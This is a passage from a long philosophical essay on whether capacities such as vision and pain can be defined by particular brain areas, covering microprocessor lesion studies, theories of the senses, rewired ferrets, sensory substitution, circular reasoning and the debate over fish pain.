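Suppose that disabling a transistor fixes the carry at 0. The circuit will still add 0 and 1 correctly, but it will get 1 and 1 wrong. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry before it draws its first picture, only Donkey Kong will fail. The transistor would then be necessary for Donkey Kong but not for Space Invaders or Pitfall, under the conditions of the experiment. It would still be wrong to call it a transistor *for* Donkey Kong, because it helps to compute a carry, which a fourth game might need too.

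The 1,565 transistors whose loss appeared harmless may not all have been unnecessary. The test ended at the first picture, so it would have missed a transistor that mattered only later in a game. The experimenters disabled transistors by forcing them on, so the test would also have missed a transistor that was already on whenever the game needed it. Switching transistors off might have produced a different list.

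Craver's original test correctly counts such a transistor as part of the mechanism that runs Donkey Kong, since running the game changes the transistor's activity and disabling the transistor stops the game. The revised test is inconclusive, because turning on one transistor does not start a game. Neither test shows that the transistor helps to compute a carry. Recording from transistors did not reveal their roles either. The activity of some depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of those that Jonas and Kording picked out was directly related to that brightness.

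Jonas and Kording acknowledge many differences between brains and this chip, including the brain's redundancy, its randomness and its hundreds of types of neuron. Most of these would make a brain harder to understand than the chip. A better objection than these differences is that a video game is a poor experimental task, because it uses so many operations at once. They agree that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, but they think it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that uses only one operation of the brain.

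Damaging larger components would give clearer results but would not solve the main problem. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. All the ones that cannot display video properly have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she has not learned how a computer produces a picture.

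### What an explanation needs

Jonas and Kording also describe what understanding the chip would involve. The processor reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip, the decoder's signals make the arithmetic unit add them. A later instruction might send the result back to memory. Unlike a complete list of the necessary transistors, this account includes what each part *computes* (how its outputs depend on its inputs) and how the parts are *organised* so that each receives the right signals at the right time.

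Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers should usually analyse a behaviour carefully before looking for its neural basis. They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. Krakauer and colleagues add that bats fly without feathers. They also imagine a child whose chess pieces are too heavy to lift. Lighter pieces would let the child play, but the weight of the pieces explains nothing about chess because it is only a background condition for playing, as a working heart is for seeing.

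Krakauer and colleagues' example from neuroscience is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another individual do the same thing. Some researchers concluded that these neurons let the monkey understand the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything, and further recordings would not substitute for one.

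*Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (Gomez-Marin, 2017) is more critical of interventions. If activating a circuit makes a cat chase a mouse, experimenters have learned that this intervention is enough to cause the chase, given everything else the cat and its surroundings contribute. They may still know very little about how or why the cat chases mice. Gomez-Marin also complains that the method lets researchers treat anything they can measure as a "behaviour", and argues that a model that can produce the behaviour would explain it better.

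Krakauer and colleagues point out that scientists know every cell and connection in the worm *C. elegans* but still have a very incomplete understanding of how these produce its behaviour. Craver and colleagues say that neuroscientists understand its retreat from a touch "start to finish". Both statements can be true, because the first is about everything the worm does and the second is about a single reflex. The reflex shows that the parts of a nervous system can explain a behaviour if one knows what they do and in what order. Researchers worked this out partly by killing individual neurons, so interventions can contribute more to explanation than Gomez-Marin's criticism suggests.

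Interventions are also the best way to test a proposed explanation. Behaviour alone is often consistent with several explanations, as with the readers who pronounce the same word equally well by different methods. Krakauer and colleagues accept that behavioural work provides understanding and neural interventions test causal claims. Jonas and Kording likewise think that testing a hypothesis about a system's structure would be reasonably easy, but that finding the right hypothesis is hard. If they had known that the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them.

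A proposed explanation also makes the results of an intervention more informative. Someone who thinks a circuit is an adder can predict that fixing its carry at 0 will make 1 + 1 come out as 0 but leave 0 + 1 unaffected. Many hypotheses could explain why a game fails to start, but few would predict that particular addition error. Otchy and colleagues' model of birdsong comes closer to this kind of specific prediction than a claim that Nif is necessary, because it reproduced the particular way the song broke down and recovered.

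## Deciding what counts as vision

Krakauer and colleagues advise researchers to study a behaviour before its neural basis, which requires being able to recognise the behaviour. For vision, researchers need a way to tell, without checking for V1, whether a creature sees. Philosophers usually approach this by asking what distinguishes the senses from one another. If we knew what makes seeing different from hearing or touching, we could ask whether a blindsight patient, a bee or a blind person with a camera sees.

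### Grice's four criteria

H. P. Grice revived the question in *Some Remarks about the Senses* (1962). He considered four criteria, which for sight come out roughly as follows:

- *Properties perceived:* sight tells us about colours, and about the shapes and movements of things at a distance.
- *Character of the experience:* seeing feels different from hearing or touching.
- *Physical stimulus:* sight responds to light, which for humans means electromagnetic waves between about 380 and 750 nanometres long.
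- *Sense organ:* we see with our eyes and the mechanism connected to them.

These criteria agree in people whose senses work normally. *Taxonomising the Senses* (Macpherson, 2011) collects cases in which they don't. A bat, for example, finds its way by calling and listening for the echoes. The stimulus is sound and the organ is an ear, so by those two criteria the bat hears. But it uses the echoes to learn the size, shape and position of objects in front of it, which people mostly learn by sight.

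Each criterion also has its own problems. It is hard to define vision by the *properties* we perceive with it, because we can feel shapes as well as see them, and only colour seems to belong to sight alone. Matthen, in *The Individuation of the Senses*, develops Grice's objection that it is difficult to explain what makes colour a visual property. If we say that colour is visual because information about it reaches us through light, we are using the physical stimulus to define vision, not the property. If we say that it is visual because experiences of colour are visual experiences, we have assumed what we wanted to explain.

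Grice thought that any account of the senses must include the *character* of experience. He imagined Martians with two pairs of eyes that both use light to detect the same properties. The Martians insist that using one pair is nothing like using the other. If we believe them, we have a reason to say that the two pairs provide different senses, distinguished only by the experiences they produce. The main objection is that this criterion is useless for most animals. As Matthen points out, we attribute vision to honeybees without knowing what their experience is like, or whether they have any. It is also hard to describe the character of an experience without mentioning what the experience is *of*, and that means referring again to the properties perceived.

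If we define vision by its *physical stimulus*, we have to decide which wavelengths count. Bees respond to ultraviolet light, which reveals markings on flowers that people cannot see. Pit vipers detect infrared with pits below their eyes, well enough that a rattlesnake blind from birth could strike its prey accurately. If ultraviolet counts as a stimulus for sight, there is no obvious reason to exclude infrared, and Macpherson asks whether radio waves and gamma rays would then count too. But if only the human range counts, a bee's response to ultraviolet isn't sight. We also can't divide the bee's sense into human-style vision and a separate ultraviolet sense, because its three types of receptor span both ranges and work together.

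The *organ* criterion requires an account of what an eye is. Bees have two large compound eyes and three small simple ones, none of them much like ours. If an eye is any organ that detects light, this criterion is the same as the previous one. Macpherson allows a wider version that includes the nerves behind the organ and even the areas of cortex they reach. That version would include V1 again, so it can't help anyone who wants to specify vision without naming a brain area. It also doesn't separate the senses cleanly. In the snake's midbrain, some neurons respond to light or infrared alone, some to either, and some only to both together. Macpherson's longer essay, *Individuating the Senses*, gives a human example, the McGurk effect. People who hear the syllable "ba" while watching lips form "ga" report hearing "da", so the mechanisms of sight and hearing must interact.

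### Keeley's criteria and Macpherson's space

Brian Keeley's *Making Sense of the Senses* (2002) starts from biologists' work on unfamiliar animal senses, such as the electric sense of some fish. His account leaves out experience, which biologists cannot ask a fish about. It says that an animal has a sense for a kind of physical energy if it has an organ that responds to that energy and connects suitably to its nervous system, it can behave differently when only that energy differs, and the system is *dedicated* to the task by its history.

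The dedication requirement excludes accidental sensitivities. Matthen repeats Keeley's example of touching a nine-volt battery with the tongue. The current causes a sensation because it happens to stimulate receptors for touch and taste. But humans have not evolved a system for extracting information from electric fields, so the sensation feels like a touch or a flavour. Sharks have evolved such a system and use it to find prey.

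Matthen objects that these conditions let in too much. Some researchers think that people can unconsciously detect a person's sex from chemicals in the breath. Keeley counts this as a sense, if it exists. Matthen replies that it may only trigger an automatic bodily response, like the change in breathing triggered by receptors that monitor carbon dioxide in the blood. He would add the condition that a sense must feed into a common system, which combines its information with that of other senses to guide action and learning. A bee that spots the right flower may still veer away if it detects a predator, so its sight meets this condition.

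Defining vision by its evolutionary history raises a different problem. Vertebrate and insect eyes evolved independently, and according to Matthen, all visual systems share only one inheritance, a family of light-sensitive proteins called opsins. Whether bees and people share a sense therefore depends on how far back one looks. Matthen accepts this and treats vertebrate and invertebrate vision as different kinds of vision.

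Macpherson proposes that we stop choosing between criteria. She treats Grice's four criteria as dimensions of a space in which every actual or possible sense has a position, and more dimensions could be added. Human vision, bee vision, the viper's infrared sense and the bat's echolocation all have different positions. Familiar names like "sight" might correspond to clusters of positions. She thinks that once we know where two senses lie and how they resemble each other, there is no further question about whether they are the same sense.

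This avoids forcing odd cases into five boxes, but it doesn't answer the question a neuroscientist asks after removing V1. Matthew Nudds, whom Macpherson discusses, had complained that scientific accounts of the senses may change the subject, because people already have a concept of a sense that they use for everyday purposes. A doctor who wants to know whether a child can see might make the same complaint about a list of coordinates. The space also has no agreed scale. Suppose one sense differs from human sight by one unit in the properties it detects and three in its organ, while another differs by three in properties and one in organ. Which is closer to human sight depends on how much weight each dimension gets, which the space does not specify.

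### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

An experiment on ferrets separated V1 from all of Grice's criteria except perhaps the character of experience. Surgeons operated on newborn ferrets, whose brains are at a very early stage of development. They removed some of the retina's usual targets and the usual input to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for hearing. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the primary auditory cortex.

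The auditory cortex developed some of the features of V1. Sur (2015), in *Cortical Development*, reports that it formed a two-dimensional map of the retina, although it normally maps the cochlea, the organ of hearing, in one dimension. Its cells were indistinguishable from V1 cells in their selectivity for the orientation, direction and speed of visual stimuli. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that cells preferring the same orientation also formed groups, as they do in V1.

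None of this shows how the animals would interpret a light. Any activity in auditory cortex might produce an experience of sound, just as pressing on a closed eye makes people see flashes, to use an example from Georgia State University's description of the research. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested this in ferrets with only one rewired hemisphere, so that half of the visual field was connected normally and the other half to auditory cortex.

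The researchers trained the ferrets with sounds and with lights that reached only the *normal* hemisphere. The ferrets could get a reward on one side after a light and on the other side after a sound (BioProcess Online, 2000). The researchers then presented lights to the *rewired* hemisphere, which had played no part in learning what a light meant. A ferret that mistook these lights for sounds should have gone to the sound side, but the ferrets went to the light side.

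The ferrets might have been using remnants of the normal visual pathway in the rewired hemisphere. To check, the researchers destroyed the visual part of the thalamus there, and the ferrets' performance hardly changed. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped detecting lights on that side but could still detect sounds. These ferrets had therefore needed their auditory cortex to respond to the lights at that time. Before losing it, they could also tell apart gratings with stripes of different widths, though less finely than through a normal visual pathway.

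The ferrets could choose only between two sides, which limits what one can conclude about their experience. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test as asking whether the new input is *more like* a light or more like a sound. An experience unlike either could still send the animal to the side for lights if it resembled a light slightly more. Hurley and Noë's *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* also reports the philosopher Ned Block's doubt that the auditory cortex's new function changed the kind of experience it produces. Both doubts concern what the ferrets felt, and it remains very likely that the animals were using light, through their eyes, to find out about their surroundings.

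*Against cortical reorganisation* raises a further doubt about whether the cortex had acquired a new function. To go to the correct side, the ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require the orientation map. Sensory areas may all perform similar operations on whatever input they receive, as von Melchner and colleagues had suggested. If so, the auditory cortex could process visual signals because it already resembled V1, and we don't know whether an area with a different structure, such as prefrontal cortex, could have done the same. This is a good reason not to conclude that any piece of cortex can do anything. But it doesn't count against the claim that the ferrets saw, since a very general operation can be used to detect light.

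Hamsters provide similar evidence. Frost and colleagues (2000) used early lesions to create two new routes from the retina to the cortex, one through the auditory thalamus and one through parts of the visual thalamus that normally receive little input from the eye. Animals that lacked the usual pathway from the retina to V1 could use either route to guide their behaviour by sight. Sur adds that cells in the hamsters' auditory cortex resembled V1 cells even more closely than the ferrets' did, although some of them responded to sounds as well as lights. The auditory cortex can also contribute to vision without brain surgery. In cats deaf from early in life, part of it helps them turn towards things they see, and cooling that part impairs this ability.

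### Seeing through the skin or ears

The rewired animals had ordinary eyes but an unusual cortex. In *sensory substitution*, the information instead enters the body by an unusual route. Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues connected a camera to a grid of vibrating pins that pressed against a blind person's back. Each pin vibrated according to the brightness of one part of the image. Later versions used a grid of electrodes on the tongue. Other devices turn the image into sound. The best known, the vOICe, scans each image from left to right and represents height by pitch and brightness by loudness.

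At first, people who use the pins notice only the sensations on their skin. Macpherson reports that with practice they come to perceive objects as out in front of them, and can identify them and find their way around. The user has to control the camera, because the changing pattern is hard to interpret if someone else moves it. A person who turns the camera to the right can learn that the image will shift to the left.

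Malika Auvray and Erik Myin (2009), in *Perception with Compensatory Devices*, asked which sense such a person is using. They applied Grice's four criteria and added three more:

- *behavioural equivalence*, or whether users can do what sighted people do,
- *dedication*, which they took from Keeley, and
- *sensorimotor equivalence*, or whether the input changes with the user's movements as it does in sight.

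Applying these one at a time gives conflicting answers. The organ is the skin or the ear, unless the camera counts as a sense organ, perhaps an artificial eye. The stimulus is light at the camera but pressure or sound at the body. The properties are partly those of sight, since users learn the shapes and positions of distant objects but not their colours. The experience is hard to classify, because users can attend either to the objects or to the buzzing on their skin. Their behaviour resembles that of a sighted person with very poor resolution. Human skin did not evolve to receive images from a camera. The effects of movement are quite similar to those in sight, as long as the user holds the camera.

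Auvray and Myin accepted that several of the criteria might seem to favour sight, but they concluded that the devices do not reproduce any existing sense. They compared the devices to tools such as pen and paper or a calculator, which let people do new things instead of restoring something they have lost. Deroy and Auvray (2012) later argued that a better comparison is reading, in which people learn to use sight for something it did not evolve to do, without acquiring a new sense. The reading comparison fits the long training that the devices require. It fits less well with reports that objects come to seem present in the space around the user, unless these reports describe quick judgements about the objects rather than perceptions of them.

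Matthen explains the disagreement by what people do to perceive. Two activities are "mutually certifying" for a property if a person can use each to check what the other indicates about it. Looking at a coin and feeling its edge are mutually certifying for shape, but not for colour, because feeling the coin cannot reveal its colour. Activities form a *perceptual system* if every pair of them is mutually certifying for all the properties that either one detects. Looking at the coin from several angles and carrying it to a brighter light belong to one system, and feeling it belongs to another. A person using the device can scan a room with the camera, which is like the activities of sight, or move their tongue against the electrodes to feel the buzz, which is touch.

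That is the most convincing account of why opinions differ, but the definition is too strict. By moonlight people can see the shape of a flower but not its colour, so looking by moonlight cannot check everything that looking by daylight reveals. Taken literally, the definition would count these as two different perceptual systems. Matthen could require the activities to share most of their properties instead of all of them, but that would bring back borderline cases.

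### Comparing the criteria with V1

The table applies Grice's four criteria and Keeley's dedication requirement to four difficult cases. The last column shows the result of using a criterion based on V1.

| Case | Properties | Experience | Stimulus | Organ | Dedicated system | Uses V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | Some | Denied by patients, but disputed | Light | Eye | Yes | No, in the clearest cases |
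| Rewired ferrets | Some, with reduced detail | Unknown, but more like light than sound | Light | Eye | Eye yes, cortex no | No, on the rewired side |
| Sensory substitution | Shape and position, but not colour | Disputed | Light at the camera, touch or sound at the body | Skin or ear, unless the camera counts | No | Possibly, in blind users |
| A bee's sight | Shape, position and different colours | Unknown | Light, including ultraviolet | Compound and simple eyes | Yes | No |

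Most people would say without hesitation that bees see, and they would probably say the same of the ferrets once they knew how the animals behaved. Blindsight is harder to classify, and people are most tempted to say that someone using sensory substitution isn't really seeing. The V1 column almost reverses this order. It excludes the bee and the ferrets, and only sensory substitution might pass.

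That possibility comes from research on people who have been blind since early life. Their visual cortex, including V1, can become active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. Hurley and Noë describe an experiment in which researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of such people while they read Braille. The readers made errors and reported missing or extra dots, so the disruption seemed to affect what they felt. *Against cortical reorganisation* is more sceptical, partly because the pulses impaired reading more when applied over visual cortex than over the area that handles touch from the reading hand, which one would expect to matter at least as much. Still, if V1 contributes to touch in any of these people, its activity is not sufficient for a sense to count as sight.

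The other columns also give awkward answers, but these are easier to reconcile with what we would ordinarily say. "Unknown" under experience leaves open whether bees see, whereas a criterion that required V1 would rule it out. "Some" under properties suits blindsight, because we hesitate to call it seeing when only some properties are detected. Light and eyes together do best in this table, but they would do worse on other cases, since light entering the eye also makes the pupil shrink, and nobody would call that seeing. Matthen's requirement that the information be available to guide action and learning excludes the pupil reflex without mentioning any part of the brain.

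These cases are admittedly a biased sample, because three of them are interesting only because V1 is missing or bypassed. Among ordinary adults, a definition based on V1 would match our judgements much better. But a definition has to cover unusual cases too, and the bee is not even unusual, since it is a common animal that finds flowers by sight.

A neural criterion could do better if it referred to an area's organisation instead of its location. Noë took the ferret experiments to show that experience can change while the underlying neural activity stays the same. *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (The Bounds of Cognition, 2010) objects that rewiring changed the structure of the auditory cortex itself. Sur's description of the connections within that cortex supports the objection. In V1, long-range connections form regular patches, while in normal auditory cortex they form bands. In rewired ferrets,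 they formed patches that were more regular than the normal auditory pattern but larger and less tightly clustered than in V1. Someone who defined vision by this kind of organisation could therefore say that the ferrets saw because part of their auditory cortex had become partly visual.

Transplants also suggest that organisation matters more than origin. Sur describes experiments in which surgeons moved immature visual cortex into the region of a rat's brain that handles touch. If they did this early enough, the tissue received signals from the touch part of the thalamus and formed the "barrels" that normally represent whiskers. Anyone who defines vision by a neural structure must therefore decide whether its origin, location or connections make it visual.

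This finer criterion might classify mammals quite well and help explain why some areas can support sight and others can't. Some philosophers would go further and include the substrate in the definition of the capacity. But researchers knew which patterns of organisation to look for because they had already found them in animals that could see. They also had to watch where the ferrets went for their reward to find out whether the new pattern worked.

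## How a definition by brain area begs the question

If we define vision as requiring V1, then bees are blind, because they have no V1. This argument is valid, but it gives someone who has watched a bee find a flower no reason to change their mind. It *begs the question*, meaning it relies on a premise that nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion.

An argument that begs the question can be logically valid but can't persuade anyone who doubts its conclusion. Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, notes that even "A, therefore A" is a valid form of argument. Most real examples are harder to spot. One from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately argues that unlimited freedom of speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interests that everyone can express their opinions without restriction. The premise restates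 the conclusion in different words, which Walton calls *equivalency* circularity. In *dependency* circularity, the premise makes a different claim, but the only way to support it is to assume the conclusion.

Philosophers have explained what is wrong with circular arguments in two ways, both of which go back to Aristotle. On the *epistemic* account, a proof should start from something better known than its conclusion, and a circular argument fails because it adds no new evidence. On the *dialectical* account, an argument is part of a discussion between two people, and a circular one fails because it gives the person who doubts the conclusion no reason to stop doubting it.

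An argument can fail in one of these ways without failing in the other. Suppose a laboratory finds modern paint in a supposedly old painting, and a dealer argues that the painting is a fake because the laboratory is reliable. If the dealer and his customer trust the laboratory only because it confirmed what they already believed about the painting, the customer will accept the argument, but neither has gained any evidence. Now suppose the laboratory has an excellent record, but the painting's owner won't trust it unless someone first convinces her that the painting is a fake. The dealer has good evidence but cannot persuade her with it. Walton considers both accounts legitimate and thinks the test is whether the argument proves something that was in doubt.

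### The missing-area argument

The argument about bees has a general form:

1. Capacity C requires area A.
2. Creature X lacks A.
3. Therefore, X lacks C.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and an anatomist can usually check premise 2. But premise 1 is ambiguous.

The premise that capacity C requires brain area A could be a *definition*, so that C means a capacity that depends on A. The conclusion that an animal without A lacks C is then true, but it only repeats the anatomy. If "vision" means seeing by way of V1, then "bees lack vision" means that bees do not use V1 to find flowers, which nobody had denied. Someone who infers more, for example that bees do no better in the light than in the dark, is using the ordinary meaning of "vision", and the definition does not support that inference.

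Premise 1 could instead be a *finding about humans*, based on people who lost A and then lacked C. The evidence for it may be excellent, but applying it to X requires another premise, that X resembles humans in this respect. Biologists often rely on premises like this, as when they test a drug on mice before giving it to people, and the inference is stronger the more alike the species are. But a creature that naturally lacks A differs from a healthy human in the respect that matters. It also differs from a human who has lost A, because that person's brain developed with A and came to depend on it.

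To reach X, someone might turn the finding into a *law* that covers every creature. The most direct test of this law is to check whether any creature without A has C. If people disagree about all those creatures for the same reason that they disagree about X, they can't carry out the test until they have settled the original question. Using the law to settle that question is therefore dependency circularity.

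Another way to support a law is to understand how A produces C well enough to show that nothing else could. An engineer doesn't have to send a helicopter to the Moon to know that it won't fly there, because she knows that rotors need air to push against. If anyone understood pain or conscious vision as well as engineers understand rotors, the missing-area argument could be very good.

People seldom define a capacity by its brain area openly, but it is easy to do so without noticing. Suppose a neuroscientist concludes from evidence in patients that V1 is necessary for vision. A critic objects that bees see without a V1. The neuroscientist replies that whatever bees do cannot really be vision, since it doesn't involve V1. The original claim was a finding supported by the patients, but the reply turns it into a definition, so no observation of a bee could count against it.

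Rejecting a counterexample does not always beg the question. Blindsight makes it reasonable to ask whether an animal that responds to light is conscious of it. This doubt begs the question only if the sole reason for it is that the animal lacks the brain area.

### Key's case against fish pain

The best-known recent use of the missing-area argument concerns pain in fish. *Nociception* is the nervous system's response to stimuli that damage or threaten the body, such as extreme heat, and it need not involve any feeling. *Pain* is the unpleasant experience that usually accompanies it in people. Bony fish such as trout have nociceptors, the nerve fibres that detect harmful stimuli, and the question is whether they also feel pain.

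In *Fish and Microchips*, the philosopher Matthias Michel lists some of the evidence that fish feel pain. Fish try to escape from harmful stimuli, and a painkiller makes them less inclined to escape. Fish injected with an irritant will leave an interesting tank for a bare one if the bare one contains a painkiller. They can also avoid a place for months after being hooked there.

Brian Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, thinks such behaviour is misleading. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2014), he pointed out that people with a complete spinal cord injury still pull back a foot from a harmful stimulus they cannot feel. Fish still escape from electric shocks after experimenters have removed the forebrain, and many still learn to avoid the shocks, though more slowly. Fish that have lost a tail fin do not seem to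 protect the injury by swimming less.

Key then listed the features of the human cortex that he thinks make feeling possible:

- separate regions for different kinds of sensory information,
- maps of the body or the visual field,
- several layers,
- columns of neurons that connect the layers, and
- strong connections within and between regions.

An animal needs all of these "or their functionally analogous counterparts". Birds appear to qualify, because some of their forebrain regions act like the layers of the cortex. Fish do not, because their pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds most closely to the cortex, has no layers and seems to process sensory information diffusely. Some fish have layers and columns lower in the brain, but he argued that these areas lack the connections needed to bind information together.

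Key (2016), in *Why fish do not feel pain*, presented this as an application of the principle that structure determines function. About forty commentaries followed, and many attacked a simpler argument, that fish feel no pain because they have no cortex. Dinets (2016) nicknamed it "no cortex, no cry" and suggested that by similar reasoning crickets must be deaf because they lack human ears.

Key (2016), in *Going beyond just-so stories*, replied that his argument had never been that simple. He had asked what processing humans need to feel pain, and which structures that processing requires. He had called those structures necessary but not sufficient, and limited the claim to vertebrates. He had never said that only humans have them, or that an animal must have a cortex to feel pain.

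This is a fair reply to the charge that he *defined* pain by the human cortex, because an opponent could in principle prove him wrong by finding the right kind of circuit in a fish. It also partly answers Lynne Sneddon and Matthew Leach's complaint in *Anthropomorphic denial of fish pain* (2016) that he does not deny pain to birds, even though bird brains are built very differently from ours.

But if regions that act like layers can replace them, then what matters is the job that layers do. To exclude fish, Key has to identify that job and show that nothing in a fish's brain does it. He suggests that consciousness involves amplifying signals and integrating information from across the brain. Shriver (2016), in *Cortex necessary for pain — but not in sense that matters*, objects that the evidence for this comes mainly from correlations with what people say about their experience. This evidence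 is again about humans, and it does not explain why integration should produce pain.

The principle that structure determines function does not show that a function needs the same structure in every animal. Key gives good examples of the principle. The olfactory bulbs support smell in both fish and humans, and spinal circuits generate the rhythm of movement in both. But all the animals in these examples have the structure in question, so the examples don't show what happens to a function in animals without its usual structure. Some vertebrates can perform a function without that structure, as when a fish hunts by sight with no V1.

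### Where the argument becomes circular

Jones (2016), in *Fish sentience and the precautionary principle*, accuses Key of begging the question by moving from "humans require these structures for pain" to "nothing without these structures feels pain". Jones replies that bats need the bones in their wings to fly, but bees fly without any bones.

That move by itself is a hasty generalisation, which is a different mistake from begging the question. Someone who generalises too quickly from humans to fish can still change their mind when they learn more about fish. The argument becomes circular if they also use the generalisation to decide which evidence about fish to accept, and two passages in the 2014 paper come close to this.

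In one of them, Key says that once we conclude that fish feel no pain, we can work out what feeling requires by comparing fish brains with mammal brains. The resulting list then provides a test for whether a vertebrate can feel, which might be useful for lizards. But if the absence of pain in fish helped determine the list, the fact that fish fail the test is not further evidence about fish. The case against fish pain would rest entirely on their behaviour.

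In the other passage, Key allows that if a painkiller acted in an animal's forebrain and reduced its reactions to injury, the animal might be capable of feeling pain. He adds that this interpretation depends on the animal having the necessary neural hardware. But evidence of pain in an animal without that hardware would show that the hardware is unnecessary. If the list of requirements determines how we interpret the evidence, no fish could provide a counterexample to it.

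These passages don't make his whole case circular, because his observations about spinal injuries and fish without forebrains are independent evidence that escaping from harm does not require pain. Those observations weaken the case for fish pain but don't prove that fish feel none.

### Is the cortex necessary even in humans?

The missing-area argument also depends on the finding about humans, which for pain is less secure than it looks. Shriver distinguishes two senses in which a region might be necessary for a person's pain. It is necessary in the weak sense if the person could not feel pain if it stopped working now, and in the strong sense if the person could never feel pain without it. Silencing an area for an hour could show only that it is necessary in the weak sense.

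Shriver's main example is the insula, a region of cortex that contributes to the unpleasantness of pain. Two groups of researchers studied patients with extensive damage to the insula on both sides of the brain, and these patients still reported pain. Key had given several reasons for discounting this result:

- some of the insula might have survived,
- the researchers had not used scans to check that it was inactive,
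- damage to the insula had disrupted pain in other patients, and
- the surviving cortex might have been enough for pain.

Shriver answers that the patients with disrupted pain had much less damage, and only on one side. He also describes a study in which Starr and colleagues scanned people with damage to one insula while applying a painful stimulus. These people could report how intense and how unpleasant the stimulus was, although the scans detected no activity in either insula. Two other areas of cortex were more active than usual, which suggests that they had taken over some of the insula's function.

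Because those two areas are also cortical, the study leaves open whether people need *some* cortex to feel pain. Shriver therefore looks for an ability that the cortical pain regions give mammals and that other animals lack. Mammals with damage to the insula or the anterior cingulate, another of these regions, still show some reactions to injury but no longer avoid places where they were hurt. Birds, reptiles and fish do avoid such places. He cautiously infers that other parts of their brains serve the same function as these regions in mammals.

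Key would reply that fish can learn to avoid harm without feeling anything. He has some reason to treat rats differently, since rats without a cerebrum cannot learn to avoid shocks, whereas many fish without a forebrain can. But this difference counts against fish pain only if the lower parts of a fish's brain cannot produce feeling, which is one of the points in dispute.

Marshall Devor, a pain researcher, goes further in *Where is pain in the brain?* (2016) and doubts that the cortex is essential for human pain. Removing the two main areas for bodily sensation does not eliminate pain. Stimulating the areas associated with pain seldom causes any, and epileptic seizures rarely begin with pain. In contrast, damaging or stimulating the cortex has striking effects on sight, hearing, smell and touch. If he is right, the claim that pain requires the cortex is less well supported, even for humans,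 than the claim that conscious vision requires V1.

Some children born with almost no cortex respond to sounds and follow objects with their eyes, but this may not settle the matter. Michel points out that nobody has measured precisely how much cortex these children have left, and that people with blindsight can also direct their eyes to things they do not consciously see.

### Other mechanisms and other meanings of "pain"

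Even if humans need a cortex to feel pain, fish might feel it by some other means. Seth (2016) made this objection in *Why fish pain cannot and should not be ruled out*, and Godfrey-Smith (2016) developed it in *Pain in parallel* with examples from invertebrates. An electric shock can make a hermit crab leave its shell, but whether it leaves depends on how good the shell is and whether the crab smells a predator. An octopus with a crushed arm grooms and protects the injury. The last common ancestor of crabs, octopuses and mammals probably lived more than 600 million years ago and had a simple nervous system, so these animals almost certainly evolved their flexible responses to injury separately.

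Godfrey-Smith argues that if pain arises in any nervous system that organises such responses in the right way, then different architectures can produce it, and an animal that lacks one of them may still feel pain. He does not claim to know whether crabs or octopuses do. Key could answer that his claim was only about vertebrates, but a fish might still have a mechanism for pain that mammals lack.

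Like Krakauer and colleagues, Riccardo Manzotti used the example of bats, which fly without feathers. Key responded that researchers should find out how feathers make flight possible and then look for something in bats that works the same way. He added that bats and birds fly very differently because of their anatomy. This is good advice for research, but the comparison still favours his critics. People knew that bats fly long before anyone understood aerodynamics. Pain in fish might also differ from human pain and still be pain, just as bats still fly even though they fly differently from birds.

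Key also complains that his critics treat the fish brain as a black box and never say which circuits produce the pain. That is a reasonable demand to make of someone who claims that fish *do* feel pain, but not of someone who claims only that his argument fails to rule it out. In a later reply, Key described "fish do not feel pain" as a null hypothesis, which researchers should try to refute by finding the mechanisms of pain. But failing to refute a null hypothesis does not show that it is true, especially when nobody knows what mechanism to look for.

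Derbyshire (2016), in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, defends the sceptical view in another way. He accepts that circuits below the cortex might give a fish an immediate, raw kind of "pain". He thinks the cortex is obviously necessary only for pain as an explicitly felt, subjective experience, and that fish pain seems absurd only if pain is a state of explicit knowing.

Requiring explicit knowledge avoids defining pain by a brain area, since one could try to test for such knowledge without looking at the brain. But it changes the question. People who worry about fish on hooks want to know whether the experience is unpleasant, and a raw experience might be very unpleasant even if the fish has no explicit knowledge of it. The same requirement might also exclude newborn babies. Derbyshire and his opponents could agree about everything that happens in a fish and disagree only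 about whether to call it "pain". Key needs a stronger conclusion, because he holds that fish cannot feel "any sort of pain" (quoted by Godfrey-Smith).

### Decapitated frogs

Anyone who accepts that unfamiliar mechanisms might produce pain has to decide which mechanisms to rule out. Michel illustrates this with a dispute that began in 1853, when the physiologist Eduard Pflüger showed that headless frogs can behave as if they had a purpose. A headless frog with a drop of acid on its thigh tries to wipe it away with the foot on the same side. If the experimenter cuts off that foot, the frog tries with the stump, hesitates, and then uses the other foot. When another experimenter put an upturned jar in the way of a brainless frog swimming to the surface, the frog swam back down and around it.

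Pflüger and others concluded that the spinal cord could be conscious. David Ferrier and T. H. Huxley denied this. Ferrier used a missing-area argument: consciousness requires a brain, and these frogs had none. A defender of Pflüger's view could have given the same kind of reply as Key's critics, that the frog's spinal cord might produce pain in its own way. The same reply could be made for a paramecium, a single-celled organism that backs away from acid.

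Most people who believe in fish pain would like to exclude the spinal cord and the paramecium. Michel argues that they cannot justify doing so:

1. To separate plausible from implausible cases of consciousness in unfamiliar creatures, one needs a necessary condition for consciousness.
2. To know whether a condition is necessary, one must test whether every conscious creature meets it.
3. To carry out this test, one must know which creatures are conscious.
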